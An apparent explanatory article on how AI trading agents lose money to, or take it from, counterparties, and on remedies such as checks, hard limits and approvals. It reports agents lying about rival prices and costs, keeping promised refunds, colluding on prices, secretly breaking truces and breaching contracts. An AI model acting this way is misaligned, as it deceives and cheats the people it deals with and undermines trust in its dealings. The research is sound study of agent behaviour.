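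Anthropic points out that the deals did not happen at random, so the $2.68 and $2.45 may partly reflect Opus agents' skill at finding more promising buyers and sellers.

Project Deal is a weak test of credulity because the traders were colleagues and Anthropic did not set out to make the market adversarial. At least one poor purchase can be explained without exploitation by the seller, because the agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

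### A year with dishonest suppliers

*Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, the company behind the office vending machines, exposes agents to deliberate cheating. An agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or attract the agent with one offer and then switch to a worse one. Honest suppliers bargain for as much as they can get, and even a reliable one may go out of business. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

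The table combines that leaderboard with the newer results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each figure is the average of five or six runs.

| Developer | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: $8,018; Opus 4.7: $10,937; Opus 5: $11,182; Opus 5.5: $9,235 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619; GPT-6 Astra: $15,515; GPT-6 Sol: $14,428 |
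| xAI | Grok 4.3: $35; Grok 4.5: $3,887; Grok 4.6: $9,047; Grok 4.7: $10,537 |

Scores have risen a lot, though not with every release. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached only $5,422. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, four times the best model's result.

A model's balance depends on stocking, pricing and planning as well as resistance to cheating, so the balance alone can't show how much the model lost to dishonest suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) separates these factors for one pair of models. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as the older Opus 4.7 did, and in one run paid more than $9,000 for an overpriced "membership". Opus 4.8 also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

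This is the clearest case of a newer model being easier to cheat than the one before it, and the losses look like the result of too much trust. But memory loss may have contributed. When an agent's history grows too long for the model to process, the software replaces it with a summary that leaves out details. If the agent loses the record of a supplier's cheating, it will treat that supplier like a new one. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had its history summarized more than twice as often. With less reasoning, Opus 4.8 did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

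Opus 4.8 also behaved better than its predecessors. Andon Labs found price-fixing but none of the other deception it had seen in recent Claude models. GPT-6 Astra never lied in these tests and has the highest score on the table, so an honest agent need not be an easy victim. Training a model to be honest could still make it easier to exploit if it also led the model to expect honesty from others.

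### False quotes and unpaid refunds

Several of the stronger agents cheated their suppliers. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied about prices by Andon Labs' standard, which counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. After its supplier refused to sell at $1.00, it falsely told a second supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's prices. It also claimed to have done business with that distributor for months, when it had been three weeks. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 to match a price of $2.45, and two steps later told someone else that this wholesaler charged $2.45.

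Claude World, an unofficial website, reports that an older model, Opus 4.6, did something similar when it got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer and ordered from no one else, although it was also buying from competitors.

These suppliers faced the same decision as the shop in the invented-discount example. Suppose a soda costs a supplier 80 cents and the buyer will pay $1.35 if it has no better offer. Matching the $1.00 quote earns 20 cents. If q is the chance that the quote is real, in which case a refusal loses the sale, holding the price is worth

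0.55(1 − q),

which is more than 20 cents whenever q is below about 0.64. A supplier that thought half of such quotes were invented should hold its price. The simulated supplier that gave in was credulous unless it had good reason to trust the buyer or had much lower costs.

This seems to conflict with the grocery trades, where lying about a price limit brought no visible gain. A rival's quote is harder to dismiss than a price limit because it describes what the buyer can get elsewhere. But Andon Labs did not test an honest request for $1.00 in the same negotiation, so the buyer may have been able to get part of the discount just by asking.

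GPT-5.5 offers a useful comparison. In the competitive version of the simulation it earned more than Opus 4.7, although it quoted suppliers' prices truthfully and refunded every customer with a complaint. Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid no refunds. (GPT-5.5 did join some price agreements in that test.)

Refund refusals are hard to interpret, because an agent that rejects every request is protected against false complaints but also cheats every customer who bought a faulty product. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6 instead promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money because "every dollar matters".

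Paying refunds costs little by comparison. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that, across six competitive games in July 2026, Opus 5 refunded a total of $8.54 and GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a game, roughly 1.5% of what it had at the end of an average game.

### Promises between rival machines

The competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score. Customers nearly always buy from the cheapest machine, which gives the agents a reason both to agree on prices and to break the agreement.

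Suppose two vending machines sell a drink that costs $1 to stock, and 20 customers a day choose the cheaper machine or split evenly if the prices are equal. At an agreed price of $3, each machine earns $20 a day. If one secretly drops its price to $2.50, it earns $30 a day and the other earns nothing. An agent that keeps trusting the agreement for another week misses out on the $140 it would have earned had its rival kept to it. Its trust is credulous if it ignores how much the rival stood to gain by cheating.

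Something similar happened in July 2026 in games between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 dropped a pricing deal with Kimi K3 and did not disclose this for a week, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both undercut Kimi K3. Over all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

GPT-5.6 Sol won the vending competition with an average of about $7,400, according to TechFeed, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5, which broke the most promises, therefore came second, though a gap of $400 over six games may be luck. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead puts Opus 5 first with an average of $11,182. TechRepublic also gives that figure as the competition result, yet writes that GPT-5.6 Sol "still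 won". Andon Labs' leaderboard confirms that $11,182 is Opus 5's score on a separate test in which each model runs a machine alone.

Kimi K3 is the agent most likely to have lost money by believing a rival, but broken truces can explain only a little of its poor result. Opus 5 made about $125 a week. If Kimi K3 would otherwise have earned as much, losing one full week's earnings would account for about 3% of the $3,800 gap between them. Losing two weeks' earnings in every game would still leave more than 90% of the gap unexplained. GPT-5.6 Sol also misled its rivals by proposing a minimum price and soon selling below it.

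Opus 4.6 may be an earlier case. Futurism reports that the model sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. How much this cost the competitors depends on whether they bought from those suppliers without comparing prices.

Proposing agreements did not guarantee success either. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 started every price agreement in five games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but finished behind both. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to such agreements, but GPT-5.5 never did.

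More recent models have mostly avoided the problem by not making such agreements. Opus 5 had proposed or joined them in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered them about thirty times and always decided against it. In the September games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930, and none colluded. An agent that doesn't rely on a truce can't lose money when a rival breaks one, but refusing truces doesn't show that it would recognise a false promise.

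### Contracts that lose money

The supply-contract study by Liang and Xu compares weak and strong models more systematically. It covers 9,840 negotiations, 2,160 of them in the basic set-up, with models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba at three levels of capability. Each contract sets a quantity and a total payment.

At the lowest level, agents signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% at the middle level and zero at the top. Too much trust is unlikely to explain these losses, because both sides could calculate their profit before signing. The instructions included the profit formulas. The buyer knew the demand, and a seller that receives a fixed payment for a fixed quantity doesn't need to know it. The weak models seem to have skipped the calculation, got it wrong or agreed despite the result.

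Stronger models also created more value. Ignoring the cost of delay, the top models achieved 98.9% of the largest possible joint profit and the weakest achieved 91.0%. The top models took slightly longer to agree, at 3.25 rounds against 2.75, which suggests they were less inclined to settle for an early offer. In theory, agreement should have taken an average of 1.25 rounds, so all the models haggled too long by that standard. When the study made delay costly, the extra rounds wasted 21% to 34% of the possible profit.

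Capability was a less reliable predictor of who got the money. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger buyer did better. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and a weaker GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. This pattern did not hold between companies. Google's top model got 67% when it bought from other companies' top models and 48% when it sold to them. Alibaba's top model got 27% as a seller, the worst result of the three.

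Alibaba's model never signed a losing contract but still gave away nearly three quarters of the surplus. Greater capability had stopped the losses but not the poor bargains, and a firm that checked only whether each contract was profitable would miss the problem. The result also limits what we can conclude from Project Deal, where both models came from Anthropic, because a stronger model may beat a smaller one from the same company and still lose to another company's model.

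### Keeping a contract and punishing a breach

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over several simulated weeks, though nothing forces either side to keep its promises. The customer makes payments, and the supplier buys ingredients, cooks and delivers. Along the way, prices change, food spoils and some deliveries go missing.

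When conditions were predictable, the agents usually agreed on contracts that both sides could fulfil and profit from. When conditions were very uncertain, only three of nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple negotiating rule did better. The study describes such a rule, which starts with a high target and lowers it as the deadline approaches:

target at round t = w + (h − w) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/β)).

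Here w is the value of walking away, h is the opening target, T is the last round and β sets how fast the negotiator concedes. With w at 60, h at 100 and ten rounds, the target at round five is 80 if β is 1 and 90 if β is 0.5. The program accepts any offer that meets its current target and otherwise proposes a contract worth slightly more than the target. Friendly messages do not affect it, and it never takes an early offer just because the offer is workable.

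Sajja and colleagues studied how agents behave after signing a contract by comparing them with calculated strategies. One strategy always keeps the contract, and another takes advantage of a partner that always keeps it. A third keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, then protects itself. This third strategy is a reasonable model of an agent that cooperates without being exploitable.

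The agents looked hard to exploit. When the other side defected, they retaliated in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games, and they kept complying while being exploited in 0% to 22.2%. An agent that gives way out of habit would probably have kept delivering to a customer that had stopped paying, so these results count against accommodation as a general trait of these models.

But the agents also broke contracts with partners that had done nothing wrong, in 16% to 90% of episodes depending on the model and setting. They kept doing this when the contracts became easier to fulfil, so they were probably not just unable to deliver. Instructions or penalties against breaking contracts lowered the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but also reduced earnings considerably.

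The high rate of breach makes the retaliation figures weaker evidence that agents respond to betrayal. An agent that would have broken the contract anyway will appear to retaliate whenever its partner happens to defect first. Clear evidence of retaliation would be a much higher rate of breach against defectors than against honest partners. That difference could be large for a model that cheats honest partners 16% of the time, but it can be at most 10 percentage points for one that cheats them 90% of the time.

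An agent must also detect a breach before it can retaliate. It can easily notice a missed payment, but it may never discover that a quote was false or that a board order was forged.

### Harder to exploit, or better at exploiting?

Newer agents are probably less exploitable in one respect, because they rarely accept a deal that is plainly worse than no deal. They also tend to resist false product claims better than older agents, although this varies between models. There is less reason to think they have steadily improved at spotting fraud, because in the only direct comparison, Opus 4.7 sent less money to cheats than the newer Opus 4.8.

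Higher earnings don't prove that a model is harder to exploit, because much of the extra money may come from weaker counterparties. In Project Deal, part of Opus's advantage came at the expense of Haiku's users. In the catering study, partners that kept their contracts lost money when others broke theirs. In Vending-Bench, the agents made extra profit from suppliers that believed invented quotes and customers who never got refunds. A fairer measure would test each model against the same counterparties. Andon Labs could, for example, publish how much each model on its leaderboard lost to dishonest suppliers, next to its final balance.

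A small loss can be just as misleading. In a test that Andon Labs published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, but it made no sales. It spent $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service.

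Other businesses found customers and lost more. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a funeral programme business that made two sales and lost $503. These losses may be mostly start-up costs, since seventy-seven hours is very little time for a new business. But they show that the agent with the smallest loss can be the one that hardly traded, and nobody has a chance to cheat an agent with no customers.

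## Which designs have cut losses, and what they cost

The right remedy depends on why an agent gives money away. An agent that believes claims too readily needs a way to check them. An agent that hedges needs the odds and payoffs set out so that it can compare the average outcomes. An agent that gives in needs a limit it cannot waive, or a requirement that someone else approve the deal. Each remedy has a cost, and the example of the invented discount shows how to weigh it.

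### Refuse, check or honour

In that shop, honouring a claimed discount is worth −1 whether or not the claim is true. Refusing is worth 5 − 13q, and paying $1 to search the message archive is worth 4 − 6q. Earlier, q was the agent's estimate of the probability that a claim was true. Here it is the share of claims that are actually true, because the owner's profit depends on that share.

| True share of honest claims | Always refuse | Always check | Always honour |
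|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.35 | 3.70 | −1 |
| 20% | 2.40 | 2.80 | −1 |
| 50% | −1.50 | 1.00 | −1 |
| 90% | −6.70 | −1.40 | −1 |

Refusing is best when q is below 1/7, checking is best between 1/7 and 5/6, and honouring is best above 5/6. Always refusing can therefore lose a lot. In the version of the shop that had promised discounts to 40 of every 100 customers, about 76% of claims were honest. Refusing every claim there would be worth −4.88 per claim, much worse than honouring every claim.

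Checking suits an owner who doesn't know q, because it is never more than $1 worse than the better of the other two rules. Always refusing can be $7 worse than the best rule, and always honouring can be $6 worse.

The quality of the check matters as much as its price. At a q of 0.2, a perfect check is worth up to $1.40 per claim. If the archive held only some of the shop's real promises, a $1 search would pay for itself only if it found at least 71% of them. The check must also use a source the customer can't add to or edit. Rereading the forged board papers would not have helped Seymour Cash, but messaging a real board member might have.

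An identity check does not show whether a counterparty is honest. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) lists twenty kinds of fraud against agents that spend money, and in six of them the counterparty is who it claims to be.

### When the remedy misses the cause

Suppose q is 0.2 and the owner has to pick a remedy without knowing which kind of agent runs the shop. The table gives the average result per claim.

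| Remedy | Credulous agent | Worst-case agent | Accommodating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pay $1 for a check and show the agent the result | 2.80 | 2.80 | −2 |
| Tell the agent to maximise expected value | −1 | 2.40 | −1 |
| Block every sale below cost | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

With the accommodating agent, the check adds $100 to the owner's losses on every hundred claims, because the agent gives the discount even when the check shows that nobody promised it. Telling the credulous agent to maximise expected value changes nothing, because it already does so with a q of 0.9. The same instruction does change the worst-case agent's behaviour, provided that the agent actually switches to its best estimate of q, which is 0.2.

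A warning about liars could fail in the same way. It might correct the credulous agent but only lower the worst-case agent's range from 0.1–0.6 to 0.05–0.5. Refusing a claim would then be worth −1.5 at worst, still less than the −1 for honouring it, so the agent would keep honouring claims.

Blocking sales below cost works on all three agents because it doesn't depend on how they reason. But it amounts to always refusing, so it costs the shop just as much as that would when many claims are honest. It also doesn't stop a customer from talking an accommodating agent down to the $10 cost, which takes the shop's whole $5 margin. An owner who is unsure of the cause would do best with a check whose result the till enforces, which is worth 2.80 with any of these agents.

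### What Anthropic changed in its shop

For the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic made several changes of this kind together. Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item in stock. It could create payment links to collect money before placing an order. When a customer asked for a new product, its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before answering.

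Payment in advance means that the agent no longer has to judge whether a customer will pay. Suppose a special order costs the shop $900 and the customer promises $1,170 on delivery. If d is the chance that the customer never pays, the order is worth

270(1 − d) − 900d = 270 − 1,170d,

which is positive only when d is below about 0.23. If the customer pays first, d no longer matters. The price of this protection is the business of customers who won't pay early.

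Claudius had been quoting prices without looking anything up, and Anthropic counts requiring it to do research first among its most effective changes. Prices generally became higher and waits longer, but both were more realistic. This remedy doesn't fit neatly under any of the three causes, because a seller that doesn't know its costs will lose money to honest customers too.

Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, did less well. It told Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision and never to price anything below a 50% margin. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

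These figures don't show that the shop gave away less. Suppose it had been granting 100 discounts of $3 and ten refunds of $15 each month, or $450 in all. A fifth as many discounts and three times as many refunds would come to $510. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

The approval rate alone shows how weak this control was. If a supervisor approved eight of every nine claimed discounts, true or not, the average result in the example would rise only from −1 to −0.62. Refusing every claim would raise it to 2.40.

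Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Suppose Claudius mishandles ten requests in a hundred. A supervisor that also errs on 10% of requests, but on unrelated ones, would miss about one of those ten mistakes. If it errs on eight of the same ten requests, it would miss eight, even though its overall error rate is still 10%.

Research on other tasks supports this explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and more often among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A chief executive built on another developer's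 model would probably have caught more mistakes, but that advantage may shrink as models improve.

We can't say how much any single change helped, because Anthropic made several together and its customers' behaviour changed too. Testing every combination of five such changes would take 32 shops. Removing one change at a time and leaving the rest in place would take fewer shops.

Simulations make this easier but don't guarantee a clear answer. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) examined two rules for hotel negotiations, one that withheld information a seller could use against the buyer and one that stopped sellers from forcing optional extras into the basic price. It warns that an apparent benefit may come from a friendlier answer format introduced with the rule. With scripted sellers, the effect on welfare was positive or negative depending on the kind of seller assumed.

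### The price of asking a person

Human approval stopped the $5 MacBooks and the email to MIT, but it is expensive for small payments. The median payment Srivastava and Paul measured was $0.007, and one human review cost about $1, or 143 times as much. A review would be worth that price in the discount example, where the archive search costs the same. For payments of $0.007, an operator willing to spend 1% of the payments' total value on review could check only about one in 14,300.

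Someone therefore has to decide which transactions a person sees, and leaving this to the agent is risky. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested whether shopping agents would hold back from buying when reviews disagreed about a feature the customer wanted, or when information about it was missing. The agents' instructions had five levels, from cautious to permissive. The models held back only some of the time, and unevenly. People, by contrast, became more cautious when evidence was weak and a seller claimed that stock was running out.

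The study also measures excessive caution, which matters because an agent that asks about everything saves its owner no work. A fixed trigger, such as a spending limit, can require approval even when the agent doesn't notice that its evidence is weak. It still depends on the person who gives the approval, as the newsroom's PlayStation 5 case suggests.

### Setting out the odds

The obvious remedy for an overly cautious agent is to make it calculate its strategy, and the possible gain is large. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, the agents kept 66.2% of the possible joint profit after accounting for delay, compared with 96.4% for a calculated strategy that updates its probabilities after each offer. Not all of the gap comes from caution, but it gives an idea of how much agents could gain by reasoning better about probabilities.

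Telling a model to be rational does little. Bini and colleagues added a sentence asking models to act as rational investors who use expected utility. Across twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by an average of 4.3% on questions about preferences and 3.3% on questions about beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no further improvement on the three puzzles where they tested it. The models were from the GPT-4 generation, and newer ones may follow such a procedure better.

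Explaining the consequences of each choice works better. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested this in the second-price auction, where several models had bid less than an item was worth to them. One prompt explained what a bidder pays after winning and after losing, and that the bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price. With this prompt, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.29.

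Other prompts helped little or made bids worse. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that mentioned it rose from 2% to 43%, but the average error fell only from $3.24 to $3.07. Telling the models to be risk-averse raised the error to $4.71, and asking them to think about their rivals' bids also increased it. These tests covered only four models, from 2024 and 2025, so the gains may not carry over to others. More capable models already bid close to the right amount and have little to gain.

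Changing the auction can also keep caution from doing harm. In an ascending clock auction, a bidder who stays in while the price is below its value can't end up worse off than if it had left, even in the worst case, so an agent that judges by the worst case has no reason to drop out early. Economists call rules with this property obviously strategy-proof. The clock helped here, as it had in the earlier auctions. GPT-4o bid too low by an average of $3.30 with sealed bids and $0.50 with the clock.

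An agent may work out which bid is best and still choose another. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models the value of an item, a short list of bids and the chance of winning with each. The best bid is the one with the highest expected profit. If an item is worth $100, a $60 bid with a 50% chance of winning has an expected profit of $20, while an $80 bid with a 70% chance has an expected profit of $14. When their room to reason was limited, the models often failed to choose the bid that ranked first in their own written figures. When they chose wrongly, they tended to pick the highest bid on the list, which was the most likely to win. Under rules where the winner pays its own bid, the mistakes reduced profit by 7 to 17% compared with always choosing the best bid.

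Like the high first-price bids described earlier, that lean looks like caution, but much of it went away when the models had room to finish reasoning. When allowed up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, five of the models closed 91 to 100% of the gap between the calculator and the same models without reasoning. For four of the five, this cost about a cent or less per decision. Asking the models to end with a list of expected profits did not help, and it made one clearly worse because the longer list ran out of space.

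Khaleti and colleagues also tested an external check, a simple program that read the figures in the model's reasoning and substituted the calculator's bid if they disagreed with the model's chosen bid. Under the tighter limit on reasoning, this raised the share of the lead recovered from 42–85% to 84–100%. Training a model to state its probabilities does not replace this check. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) taught a small model to report what it thought the other side wanted, but the model learned to report its beliefs better than to act on them.

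### How much each side should know

A marketplace can also reduce losses by controlling what the agents know about one another. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models, mostly against copies of themselves, in three markets:

- In the trading market, two agents swapped two kinds of goods that each of them valued differently.
- In the bargaining market, a buyer and a seller took turns naming a price for one item.
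- In the double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. Software paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, and so on down the list. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

At the lowest level of disclosure, agents received no private figures except their own. At the coarse level, they also learned which goods the other side preferred, whether a profitable price existed, or how the buyers and sellers ranked by value and cost. At the full level, they received everyone's exact figures.

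In the auctions, full disclosure cut the gains that Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised from 94.6% of the maximum at the coarse level to 64.1%, and those of Grok 4.7 agents from 97.4% to 62.1%. Suppose an item is worth $80 to a buyer and costs the seller $20. If they have only a hint of each other's figures, the buyer might bid $60 and the seller ask $40, and they trade at $50. If they know the exact figures, the buyer might bid $30 and the seller ask $70, and they lose a deal that would have gained them $60 between them. The agents behaved roughly this way. Sellers running on every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers running on nine of the ten offered less.

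Agents that knew exactly how much there was to win demanded too much of it. They neither believed a lie nor gave way, and telling them to bargain harder would probably have made the results worse.

In the trading market, the effect of exact values depended on the model. They helped Claude Sonnet 5 find better swaps, raising its total gains from 72.1% of the maximum with hints to 85.6%. GPT-6 Sol's gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8%. When there were ten kinds of goods instead of two, and good swaps were harder to find, exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models.

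Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator, a third copy of the model that proposed a swap for both agents to accept or reject. The mediator came close to the maximum when it had exact values, while agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with hints. A platform could therefore collect exact values without passing them on, though owners would have to trust the platform with that information.

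For a single owner, the value of inside knowledge depended on which side made the offer. Knowing the buyer's exact value raised the seller's share for all ten models when the seller made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but it did not help sellers with nine of the ten when the buyer made the only offer. This may help explain why the informed side did worse in the grocery trades, where both sides named prices simultaneously.

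### A false cost and a blocked sale

Two conversations from the bargaining market show what a fixed limit can and can't do. In one, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of $22.40 negotiated with a GPT-5.1 buyer who valued the item at $26.60. The buyer offered $25. The seller calculated in its private notes that this would bring a $2.60 profit, but it told the buyer that $25 was below its cost. The buyer then wrote in its notes that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above $25, and raised its offer to $26. The seller claimed that this was below its cost too and rejected it.

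The false claim seems to have changed the buyer's belief, though one conversation isn't enough to prove that it caused the higher offer. The seller earned nothing from it because the two sides made no deal. A price limit would not have helped the buyer, since every offer it made was within its limit.

In the other conversation, both agents were Claude Sonnet 5. The buyer valued the item at $41.40, and the seller came down from $70 to $55. The buyer accepted, although it had calculated in its private explanation that it would lose $13.60 and had recommended rejecting the offer. The software blocked the sale. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted 13 loss-making purchases or sales in the main bargaining experiment, and the software blocked all of them. In 11 of these, the model had recommended rejecting the deal in its explanation.

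The model had already reached the right answer in those 11 decisions, so it isn't clear that better information or help with arithmetic would have fixed them. A hard limit catches them with little downside, since it blocks only deals that lose money. But the blocked sale left both sides with nothing, even though the seller's cost was $35 and any price between $35 and $41.40 would have suited them both. Sending the agents back to negotiate might have saved the deal.

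### Feedback and training

Limits stop agents from making deals at a loss, but not from making poor deals. Prompts meant to get better deals have had mixed results. Requiring agents to name something they wanted in return for each concession did not help in the car negotiations in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, and instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference in Project Deal.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* gives the agent a score to work towards instead. For a buyer, the score is

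1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR.

CS is the buyer's share of the surplus. NP is the drop from the seller's opening price, as a fraction of the gap between that price and the seller's cost. AR measures how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted. The researchers chose the weights to match the judgements of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations.

The buyer has to estimate the seller's cost. Suppose a camera seller opens at $550 and the buyer's limit is $500. If the buyer thinks the camera cost the seller $400, a price of $450 gives a CS of 0.5 and an NP of 0.67. If the seller's concessions lead the buyer to lower that estimate to about $350, the same price gives a CS of only 0.33 and an NP of 0.5. The lower scores give the buyer a reason to keep bargaining, whereas many buyers in earlier experiments stopped once the price was within their budget.

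The table gives averages for six buyer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, against a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. The fixed schedule raises the buyer's offer in equal steps from 50% to 100% of its budget, whatever the seller does.

| Method | One product: score | One product: deals | Several products: score | Several products: deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason before each move | 1.582 | 96.4% | 1.541 | 92.0% |
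| Fixed schedule | 0.997 | 36.2% | 1.114 | 57.0% |
| MERIT feedback | 1.747 | 96.6% | 1.789 | 96.1% |

Feedback raised the score by 10% for one product and 16% for several products, without losing deals. Some improvement was to be expected, because the researchers gave the agents the scoring formula and then graded them by it. But they report that the agents' prices and profits agree with the scores, and in separate tests another model that judged the conversations also preferred those with feedback.

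Nothing the other side says can change the fixed schedule, but with one product it lost almost two thirds of the deals, so it would have to earn about 2.7 times as much per deal to make up for them. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash buying one product, it scored higher than the feedback did, even though it closed only 67.1% and 76.7% of deals.

Training can build such habits into the model. The MERIT researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on negotiations that people had preferred. When it negotiated over several products, its score rose from 0.986 to 1.459 and its deal rate from 65.3% to 93.1%, but it hardly improved when there was only one product.

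Rewarding results directly seems to have larger effects. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a mid-sized model rewarded for its economic results won more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, and held up against hostile counterparties. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* used the same kind of training for a seller, which learned to open with a high price and probe for the buyers who would pay most.

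An owner should watch what else such training teaches, since the agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit also became less honest.

### Doubt the claim, then count the odds

One sensible policy is for an agent to be sceptical of claims but use ordinary expected value once it has checked the facts. Being sceptical means asking how often someone would make the claim if it were false, not assuming that everyone lies. If 60% of claimed discounts are real but the agent thinks only 5% are, it refuses instead of checking and loses $3.20 per claim.

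After a reliable check, the agent knows whether the shop made the promise, so extra caution would only give away money. Checks also provide an estimate of the share of honest claims, which is needed to calculate expected value. Testing one claim in ten at random would cost 10 cents per claim on average and would show the owner whether that share was falling as word spread.

Claims that nobody can check are harder to handle, and the worst-case rule is not automatically safe for them. In the discount example, the largest loss comes from offending an honest customer, so a worst-case agent that knew nothing about q would honour every claim, including false ones.

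The case for the rule is much stronger when the largest loss comes from trusting someone. Erlei and Meub studied such a market with GPT-5.1 agents in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026). A buyer has either a big or a small problem, both equally likely, and only the seller can tell which. Solving it is worth $10 to the buyer. A dishonest seller can provide a cheap treatment that fixes only small problems and charge the price of the expensive one. Against such a seller, the buyer's expected gain at price p is 5 − p. Staying out of the market is worth $1.60, so a buyer that judges by the worst case enters only if the price is at most $3.40.

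When the agents met only once and no rules restrained the sellers, prices were mostly far above that, and buyers mostly stayed out. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and buyers came in, although sellers told to maximise their own income kept cheating almost every time. Where buyers could recognise these sellers from one round to the next, they earned $55 in total, compared with $102 if they had all stayed out. A buyer who assumed that sellers would cheat would have refused deals that were bad on average under that assumption. But where buyers could not recognise the sellers, they earned $160, so staying out would have been a mistake. Erlei and Meub conclude that buyers considered how low prices were but not what sellers stood to gain by cheating.

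Making sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem worked better than relying on buyers' judgement. Every buyer took part under this rule. Sellers still overcharged, but at a typical price of $8 a buyer was sure to gain $2, more than it could get by staying out.

A shop can do something similar for itself. Take the $900 special order again, but suppose the customer is new, won't pay the full price in advance, and has somewhere between a 2% and a 30% chance of not paying. With a best guess of 10%, the order is worth $153 on average, so an expected-value agent accepts it. But that guess rests on no evidence, and if the shop has only $1,000 in the bank, one default would nearly ruin it. At 30%, the order is worth −$81, so a worst-case agent declines. A non-refundable deposit of $270 would raise the worst case to zero, and with any larger deposit the worst-case agent would accept the order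 too.
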